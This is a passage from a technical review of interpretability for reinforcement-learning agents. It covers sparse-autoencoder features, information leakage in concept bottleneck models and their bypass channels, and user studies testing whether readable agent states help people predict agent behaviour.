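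This division could help a reader interpret the features, since "which zone" and "where in the zone" are natural questions, but individual features may not have a meaning. There are also many features to read. In related models, 30–65% of the entries were typically active, which is more than 100 at a time even in the smallest model.

The features may also track something other than what a person wants to know. When a robot arm moved a cube, changes in the set of active features had a correlation of 0.87 with the arm's movement and only 0.05 with whether the gripper was touching the cube. An extra loss that kept the active set stable from frame to frame changed these figures to 0.40 and 0.61. The researchers could tell this was an improvement because they already knew contact mattered.

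### Can the labels be trusted?

The features with the clearest names come from agents whose input was already readable. For example, the label "total is between 17 and 21" is easy to find when the agent receives the total as a number.

| Study | Agent's input | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Symbols for objects and moves | Researchers' list of shapes and buckets |
| Jiang and colleagues | Cards, or a spacecraft's position and motion | Researchers' concepts, combined by a search |
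| Rogers and colleagues | Camera images | Vision-language model |
| Pravetz | Go board, or pixels in Breakout | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Numbers describing nearby units | Parts of the agent's observation |
| Kuang and colleagues | Images | Researchers' knowledge of zones and contact |

A label can also depend too much on the examples used to choose it. Tan and colleagues described individual features from the 64 decisions in which each was most active, and Rogers and colleagues used three clips. A feature may respond to something else when it is only moderately active, and a person watching the agent will see those moments too. Testing labels on new examples, as Rogers and colleagues did, can reveal this problem.

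Features also change from run to run. Pravetz repeated the clustering on the same hidden states with three random seeds, and the resulting groupings scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means chance agreement. This score doesn't depend on how the groups are numbered, so the low value means that many positions were grouped together in one run but separated in another. A second measure, of shared information, was higher at 0.59, which suggests that some broader structure persists. Even so, a label for C16 might not fit any group in the next run.

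To improve sparse autoencoders, researchers need to be able to compare them, but the usual tests are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders trained on language models. Two of its scores measure the effect of removing the features tied to a particular concept. In some settings, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse.

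Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the designs, and on several of the others a different design scored best in each repetition. Four of the seven measure only how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, and OpenVLA's failures show that good reconstruction is not enough. The score for automatic labels, which tests descriptions on new examples, barely changed when Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder, but it did not differ reliably between designs.

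The most reliable test that Chanin found uses 113 sets of labelled text to check whether a few features are enough to predict a known concept. Researchers could build a similar test for game-playing agents from the variables that Anand and colleagues located in the Atari console's memory. In Pong, such a test would show whether any single feature tracks the ball's height.

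## Does a named variable carry only what its name says?

A named variable can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which is called leakage. Suppose a Pong agent has the concept "ball above paddle", and its concept predictor outputs 0.91 on one frame and 0.97 on another. A person reads both as "yes", but the output might be 0.97 whenever the opponent's paddle is in the upper half of the screen and 0.91 whenever it is in the lower half. The policy receives the exact number, so it can learn to act on the opponent's position, which is not on the list of concepts.

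A concept can be 100% accurate and still leak extra information, because predictions of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as correct. The usual training loss for a true concept, $-\ln p$, differs only slightly between them, at 0.094 for 0.91 and 0.030 for 0.97. When the predictor and policy train jointly, training favors the leak if the improvement in the agent's play outweighs this small increase in loss. Numerical concepts can leak too. A person would read ball heights of 100.2 and 100.4 as row 100, but the decimals could carry other information.

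### Evidence from image classifiers

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. A model that received the true value of the tenth concept had an average error of 0.80 in its grades. When a model instead had to predict this concept from the X-ray and then grade from its prediction, the error depended on how its two parts were trained. Trained separately, they had an error of 0.79, as one would expect without leakage. Trained jointly, they had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 achieved with all ten concepts. The jointly trained model's prediction must have carried information about the grade that the concept itself lacks.

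Training the predictor first, without any knowledge of the task, doesn't always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a predictor on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the images. Both concepts were therefore always false. A second network then had to judge from the predictor's two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how closely a digit resembles a 4, which differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

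Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts lacks one that the task needs. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The score was the chance that a "yes" case ranked above a "no" case. Predictions based only on the true values of those two concepts can score at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concepts also carried information about the third number.

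Two reinforcement learning studies have run a related check by replacing every predicted concept with its true value during play. If the policy relies on leaked information, its return should fall. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, did this with jointly trained agents that saw part of a grid world as an image, and their reward fell very slightly. In the simulated tag game of Zabounidis and colleagues, agents with all five kinds of concept won more often with true values, at 84% instead of 83% in the smallest game and 86% instead of 78% in the largest.

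Leakage therefore seems to have mattered little to these agents. But replacing predicted values with true ones also corrects ordinary prediction errors, and the gain from that could hide a loss from removing leaked information. Both lists of variables also covered most of what the agents needed, so the agents had little to gain from leakage. The one-concept and missing-digit experiments, which show leakage most clearly, appear to have no counterpart in reinforcement learning.

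### Minimal concept bottlenecks

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training loss. The loss requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. A component could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck, adds a penalty on

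$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information that component $Z_j$ gives about the image $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known. This is zero only if the image affects the component through the concept alone. It can't be computed directly, so the method trains the component to be predictable from the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder outputs a value $f_j(x)$ and adds standard normal noise, and the penalty is

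$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - t_j\big)^2,$$

where the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. A weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty against the losses for the task and the concepts.

In the Pong example, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to internal values of about 2.3 and 3.5, with penalties of 0.24 and 0.11. Both penalties are zero only when both values are 3, and the component then no longer shows where the opponent is. The noise also helps by obscuring any small difference that remains between the values.

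The researchers tested the method on five sets of images. MPI3D and Shapes3D show simple objects. The task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts were other properties, such as size. CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), CUB (birds) and AwA2 (animals) contain photographs, and the task was to classify them. The researchers deliberately left some properties off each concept list, then measured how much the representation revealed about these missing properties beyond what the concepts imply. The table gives this leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the missing properties, with task accuracy in brackets.

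| Images | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Minimal, light penalty | Minimal, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% (100%) | 28.1% (99.9%) | 10.7% (92.7%) | 0.0% (24.9%) |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% (100%) | 18.1% (100%) | 2.5% (100%) | 0.0% (30.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% (72.1%) | 18.5% (73.8%) | 18.0% (72.4%) | 17.6% (70.5%) |
| CUB | 3.8% (77.4%) | 3.8% (77.6%) | 3.4% (78.3%) | 2.4% (73.5%) |
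| AwA2 | 1.5% (91.6%) | 1.4% (91.1%) | 1.0% (90.6%) | 0.7% (88.7%) |

The ordinary bottleneck reached 100% task accuracy on Shapes3D, although the last column suggests that its concepts support only about 30%. Nearly all of its apparent reasoning from concepts was leakage. The heavy penalty removed the leakage without making the concepts less accurate, and Almudévar and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of task accuracy shouldn't count against the penalty.

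A low leakage score does not rule out leakage. On Shapes3D, the light penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. The score covers only floor and wall colour, so it would miss a component that carried the object's shape directly. On CIFAR-10, even the heavy penalty removed little leakage, and the researchers acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images. A game screen may be closer to Shapes3D than to photographs, but the researchers did not test agents.

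They also tested whether the bottlenecks kept information irrelevant to the task. In Shapes3D, the ordinary bottleneck kept 20.6% of the information about orientation, while the minimal version kept none at any penalty strength. Correcting concepts by hand also worked better with the minimal version when the penalty was light or medium. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the errors.

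### How to test a named variable

One test is to round every yes-or-no concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the policy, then compare the return over many games. If the return doesn't change, the policy wasn't relying on the fractions. If it falls, the fractions carried something useful, but this may be harmless. For example, a value of 0.55 might mean that the ball is almost level with the paddle, which would help the policy play well. The policy may also play badly just because it never received an exact 0 or 1 in training, so a researcher should retrain it on the rounded values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same comparison to define leakage, as the information about the answer that is lost when the values are rounded.

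A researcher can find out what has leaked into a concept by trying to predict other variables from it alone. In Pong, one small network would predict the opponent's height from only the model's value for "ball above paddle", and a second would predict it from the concept's true value. This second network is an essential baseline because the opponent follows the ball, so even a perfect concept carries some information about the opponent. Leakage is how much more accurately the first network predicts the height than the second does.

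*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a standard score of this kind for a classifier's answer. The score is the information that the predicted concept gives about the answer minus the information that the true concept gives, as a fraction of the total uncertainty about the answer. Negative values count as zero. For an agent, the score could use the action or the opponent's position instead of the answer. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottlenecks, uses the same score.

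A low score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored lower only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

A researcher can test whether the policy uses a concept by setting the concept's value by hand and leaving everything else unchanged. If "ball above paddle" goes from 0 to 1, the agent should move up more often. The action should change in the direction the name implies, whereas Pravetz's forced changes to unnamed concepts could show only that the move changed. In the tag game, forcing both defenders to pursue the same target lowered their win rate, as expected. Passing this test shows that the policy uses the concept as named, but the policy may also use leaked information.

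Breaking a correlation in the environment can reveal this. The hidden-opponent test of Delfosse and colleagues is an example, and a concept bottleneck makes such a test more informative. Suppose the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball moves normally:

- If "ball above paddle" becomes inaccurate, the predictor was inferring the ball's position from the opponent.
- If the concept stays accurate but the agent plays badly, the policy was probably using leaked information about the opponent.
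- If the agent still plays well, it did not depend on this correlation, though it may depend on others.

Shuffling the labels tests the whole training method. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes training each image with the concept labels of another image. Those labels contain no information about the answer, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. A Pong version would give each frame the labels of a random other frame and compare the trained agent with one that can't see the screen.

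### Why setting a value by hand can mislead

Concepts depend on each other, so changing one by hand can create a combination that never occurs. Suppose a list includes "ball above paddle" and the vertical distance from the paddle to the ball. If the distance puts the ball 20 rows below the paddle and someone sets "ball above paddle" to true, the two inputs contradict each other. The policy never learned what to do in this case, so we can learn little from its action about how it uses either concept in normal play.

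Even the value itself can be unfamiliar. Many bottlenecks turn an internal number into a probability with a function that reaches 1 only at infinity. Almudévar and colleagues explain that researchers therefore usually replace "true" with the component's 95th percentile, a high value it has taken before. That value may also contain leaked information.

Grupen checked for this problem in a two-agent cooking game. Overwriting an agent's estimate of which way its teammate was facing reduced the team's reward. To test whether this happened only because the new values were unusual, Grupen compared directions the teammate often faced with directions it rarely faced. The reward fell in both cases, which suggests that the agents used this concept. But the check covered only one concept at a time, not unusual combinations of concepts. Swapping in a complete set of concepts from a real frame avoids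 impossible combinations, and so does changing the game itself, for example by moving a ball.

Correcting a mistake can also do harm. Suppose the predictor places both the ball and the paddle three rows too low, at row 103 instead of row 100. The policy compares the two positions and correctly keeps the paddle still. Correcting both positions would not change this, but if a person corrects only the ball's, the ball appears to be three rows above the paddle, and the agent moves the paddle away from the right position.

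In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of correcting only some of a classifier's concepts. They found that these partial corrections did more harm when the concept list was incomplete. Training the model to do well when all its concepts are correct did not reliably prevent this harm, but adding a penalty for any correction that increases the error reduced it substantially.

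The tag game with real robots may contain an example of a variable that carries more than its name says. The defenders won 80% of games when the program corrected only the opponents' directions and distances. When it also corrected range and target, leaving only the strategy uncorrected, they won 60%. With everything corrected, they won 95%. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the extra corrections made the strategy predictions worse. But the main real-robot tests had only 20 games per condition, so the difference between 80% and 60% could also be chance.

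### Channels that bypass the concepts

A bypass is a channel of unnamed numbers that the policy receives alongside its concepts, as in the tag game. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a bypass in image classifiers. In one task, the model had to choose among 100 classes, and the concepts were 20 broad categories of five classes each. The category alone therefore allows at most 20% accuracy.

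To test each model, the researchers gave it the true concepts, the concepts of another randomly chosen image, or the bypass numbers of another randomly chosen image.

| Model | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Random concepts | Random bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Plain bypass | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Bypass with correlations reduced | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
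| Bypass with information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

The bypass raised accuracy from 11% to 60%. But with random concepts, the plain version still scored 59%, so its predictions depended little on the concepts a person would read. Its accuracy improved with true concepts, which would have hidden this problem, so the researchers argue that correcting concepts is not a sufficient test.

Reducing correlations didn't help here, because two sets of numbers can be uncorrelated and still share information. The tag-playing agents relied on reducing correlations, so their bypass may have duplicated their concepts. The information penalty, which discourages any statistical dependence between concepts and bypass, worked much better. On bird photographs, where the concepts nearly determine the species, it reduced accuracy when the concepts were random from 75% to 19%, still well above the 2% of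 a model with no bypass.

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) applied the same penalty to agents in a game of deception. They also prevented the reward from influencing the concept predictor, so reward could not train it to leak information. In preliminary results, cooperating agents with named beliefs and a bypass earned 2.21 points, compared with 1.89 without named beliefs. They did not test random concepts or random bypass numbers, so it is unclear how much the policy relied on the beliefs.

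Requiring independence can also remove useful information. In Pong, a bypass that is independent of the ball's height can't carry the opponent's height, because the two are closely correlated. That might prevent a shortcut, but it would also keep the agent from learning to aim away from the opponent.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with a 500-number bypass was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model designed not to leak. The two models' concepts were about equally accurate. Extra training on true concepts made the bypass model respond well to corrections, and the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were nearly the same in both models.

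This is good evidence that a model with a bypass can still use its concepts, but it doesn't show that a person can follow the model's decisions. The five largest weights may match while 500 smaller ones together decide the answer, and the concepts alone can't account for the extra 25 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain an incomplete task either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is true, but when a model without leakage is wrong, a person can at least see that a concept is missing.

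The proposed conditions for harmless leakage are that the bypass supplies information the concepts lack, and that each concept's information stays in its own component. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still perform arbitrarily badly after a concept is corrected. One reason is that the bypass stays fixed when a concept changes. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) address this with a model that learns how concepts and bypass numbers vary together, so that correcting a concept also updates the bypass.

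### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give the policy only hard concepts, rounded to 0 or 1. This would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but it would also remove legitimate uncertainty, such as when the ball is hidden for a frame. Training the predictor and the classifier separately on hard concepts also lowers accuracy, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Even hard concepts can carry extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless ones captured more about simple images than expected.

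Information penalties let concepts keep intermediate values during training, but someone has to choose their strength. The model can still solve the task through a leak if the penalty is too light, as on Shapes3D, and performance falls if it is too heavy. Reinforcement learning may be especially sensitive to this choice because the agent also has to learn from rewards. In Grupen's experiments, which used an ordinary concept loss, agents matched the usual reward when the weight on that loss was 0.5 or less. At 5 or more, they earned no reward except in the simplest environment.

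A fuller list of concepts reduces the pressure toward leakage, since the concepts themselves supply more of what the policy needs. But a longer list is harder to read, and each added concept is another variable that can carry hidden information. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that with enough concepts, even randomly chosen ones preserve the information needed to tell classes apart. A complete list also doesn't guarantee that each variable carries only its own concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model all three concepts it needed, each component still partly predicted the other two.

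In Pong, adding the opponent's height to the list of named variables would remove the main reason to encode it in "ball above paddle". The policy would then have direct access to the variable the shortcut relies on, but a person could see that variable on the list and test the policy without it.

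## Do people understand an agent better when they can read its state?

Only an experiment with people can show whether reading an agent's state helps them understand the agent. Probe scores, disentanglement scores and leakage tests don't involve a person reading the representation. A Pong agent's list of variables could do well on all of them and still not help people predict the agent's next move better than watching the screen does. Researchers have run few experiments with people, and none of those described below compares people who can read an agent's state with people who can't.

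### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels.

At the most demanding level, experts do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with a system's help, and researchers measure whether the doctors make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also testing how much explanations written by people help with the same task. For a game-playing agent, the real task might be finding a fault. Delfosse and colleagues found one by reading a decision tree: their Pong agent followed the opponent's paddle. But they were reading their own agent, and they didn't test whether other people would find the fault more often with the tree than without it.

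At the next level, people without special training do a simplified task. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. For a Pong agent, they might say what would have made it move down instead of up.

The third level involves no people and uses a formula instead, such as a count of the branches in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of model is interpretable. It can also suit methods that are still immature, or cases where an experiment with people would be unethical.

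Forward simulation measures simulatability, a person's ability to predict the agent's action from its state. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* proposes an easier way to estimate simulatability, using the time and memory a computer needs to run the policy. This estimate doesn't measure whether readable variables help, because renaming "ball height" to "F1" would not change the time or memory needed.

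### How often researchers test with people

Saulières counted 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which 55, slightly under a quarter, included a user study. An earlier survey found user studies in a similar share, 16 of 74 papers, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

The share appears much lower in explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. However, they searched for explainability keywords, so their total may include many papers that don't propose an explanation method.

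When researchers do involve people, they often ask for opinions instead of measuring what people can do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticises this because opinions don't show whether an explanation works and can depend on how a question is phrased.

### Do named concepts teach people to play?

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023, *State2Explanation*) tested whether explanations made of named concepts help people play a game themselves. They trained agents to play two games and used a separate network to match the agents' moves to sentences about concepts that experts had defined. In Connect 4, where players drop discs into columns to line up four, one sentence recommended column 4 because a disc there would help control the centre and make a line of three.

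The researchers recruited 75 Connect 4 novices online. Each person played three scored games, watched the agent play three games, and then played three more scored games. Another 105 novices did the same with Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, except that they watched only one game. Each condition had 15 people. The table shows the average change in their scores, which are on different scales for the two games.

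| What people saw with the agent's moves | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move in words | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move and its estimated value | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts chosen by the network | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Correct concepts | 0.26 | – |
| Network's concepts, only the urgent ones | – | 0.03 |
| Network's concepts, repeated steps combined | – | 0.10 |
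| Both changes | – | 0.16 |

In Connect 4, only the explanations that used concepts helped people. The same kind of explanation made no difference in Lunar Lander, where the agent acts many times in quick succession and nearly every action came with the same reasons: moving towards the centre, slowing down and reducing tilt. People improved significantly only when the explanations both left out the less urgent concepts and combined repeated steps into one sentence. Pong also involves many quick actions, so a running list of concepts might need similar editing.

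The Connect 4 result is weaker than it looks, because players score points for doing what is recommended in the sentences. A player gets one point for taking the centre, one for three in a row, five for blocking the opponent's win and ten for winning. People could therefore raise their scores by following the advice without winning more games.

The experiment also measured how well people played, not how well they understood the agent. The network attached these concepts afterwards, so the agent didn't use them to choose its moves. The sentences might have taught people just as well if the agent had moved for different reasons.

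### Can people predict what the agent will do?

*CausalXRL* describes a small test of prediction. Eight experts with more than seven years' experience of strategy games watched an agent play MicroRTS, a simple war game in which two sides gather resources and build units. The state was a list of unit counts that experts had chosen, such as the number of enemy barracks. The method learns from recorded games how a change in one count affects the others and draws the result as a graph with arrows.

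Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it. Each person took part in both conditions, with different questions in each. If each answered one question per condition, four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse. If the graph didn't help and the questions were equally hard, all four differences would favour the graph by chance one time in 16. The researchers call the results exploratory.

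The comparison has other problems. People without the graph could look back at earlier moments of the game and see how much each feature had contributed to a decision, while people with the graph couldn't look back. One question asked which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph's arrows nearly give the answer. Both conditions also used named features, so the experiment tested the effect of the graph, not of a readable state.

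The researchers also tested, without human participants, whether their causal models matched the behaviour of trained agents. In a two-player version of Pong with 12 features, the models predicted the agent's action correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a decision tree. An explanation has to match the agent to be useful, but this result doesn't show that a person looking at the graph could make the same predictions.

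People can also predict an action without understanding the state. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one state, feature 13 is 6.81, above the first threshold of 0.81; feature 7 is 0, below 1.97; and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08. These three comparisons lead to action 7.

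A person can do this task by comparing two numbers, without knowing whether feature 13 has anything to do with a ghost. A high score would show that people can follow the tree, but not that they know what the agent responds to. The experiment also had no group that predicted actions without the tree. Qian and colleagues list giving the features meanings as future work.

### Feeling that one understands

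People can report high understanding without high measured performance. In experiments by Das and colleagues, people in every condition tended to agree that their play had improved, including those who saw no explanation and whose scores had not risen.

The eight strategy-game experts also rated the graphs for individual game situations highly, giving them between 4.38 and 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and completeness, and between 4.00 and 4.75 on three questions about trust, on a scale from 1 to 5. But they rated only the graphs, so the ratings don't show whether the graphs increased trust compared with the other display. Two arrows that formed a loop confused one expert, who understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained.

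Towers and colleagues more thoroughly measured the gap between how well people think they understand an agent and how well they actually do. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people, recruited online, a game screen with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study tested four kinds of explanation, none of which was a readable state.

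| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the sentence were only slightly better than guessing. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right 21% of the time. With the heat map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with different tasks, in which people were also confident but inaccurate.

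Readable states could cause the same problem. When a panel shows "ball above paddle", a viewer may assume that the agent moves up for that reason, even if its policy follows the opponent.

### A readable state with an unreadable policy

Raman and colleagues' Pong policy has 57 named inputs, but computing its two layers of 256 units takes $57 \times 256 + 256 \times 256 = 80{,}128$ multiplications for each action. A viewer can't do that while watching a game, but might learn from experience to predict many of the actions.

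*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cites the researcher Zachary Lipton's argument that a deep decision tree can be harder for a person to read than a compact neural network.

People who correctly predict an agent's individual actions may still know little about how well it will do. Qian and colleagues trained two simple models to imitate the same Lunar Lander agent from named quantities such as speed and angle. A decision tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the agent's return. Another model agreed in 73% of states and earned 198%. Someone who predicted actions as accurately as the tree could therefore be badly wrong about how the landing would go. Studies should ask people about the agent's outcomes and goals as well as its next action.

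### A sound test in Pong

A good experiment would use an agent whose policy takes only a list of named variables as input. It would randomly assign people to watch the agent with or without that list displayed, and both groups would see the same games for the same length of time. The display must not include the chosen action, because people asked to predict the action could then copy it.

The choice of test situations matters most. In ordinary play, the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so a person who wrongly believes that the agent follows the ball will still predict its moves well. The researchers would need to test people on situations where the opponent's paddle and the ball are at different heights. For example, they could hold the opponent's paddle at row 70 while the ball is at row 130 and the agent's paddle is at row 100. An agent that follows the ball will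 move down, but one that follows the opponent will move up.

A study should show people both an agent that follows the ball and one that doesn't, one at a time, so that someone who always assumes the agent follows the ball scores only 50%. Without this balance, people can score high without understanding the agent. For example, one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its games, so anyone could have predicted it perfectly.

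The list might not reveal the shortcut, because if it includes both the ball and the opponent, it doesn't show which one the policy uses. A third group should therefore see the list and a small decision tree that is the agent's actual policy. A fourth could see the same tree and values with the names replaced by F1, F2 and so on. If the researchers then hid the lists and trees and asked for predictions from the screen alone, the difference between these two groups would show how much the names had helped people learn.

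Participants who predict an agent's actions should also explain their predictions, since a correct prediction can be a lucky guess. *xSRL* (2024) describes studies in which 270 people answered questions about what an agent would probably do and why. Studies should measure trust and satisfaction separately from understanding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations and 33 did not. The researchers planned to measure how accurately participants recognised the causes of an agent's failures, and to assess satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately.

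The groups would have to be larger than those in most of the studies above. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experiment needs about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. A positive result would still apply only to Pong. Das and colleagues found that an explanation that worked in Connect 4 failed in Lunar Lander, so researchers would have to repeat the test in a more complex task before assuming that the benefit carries over.
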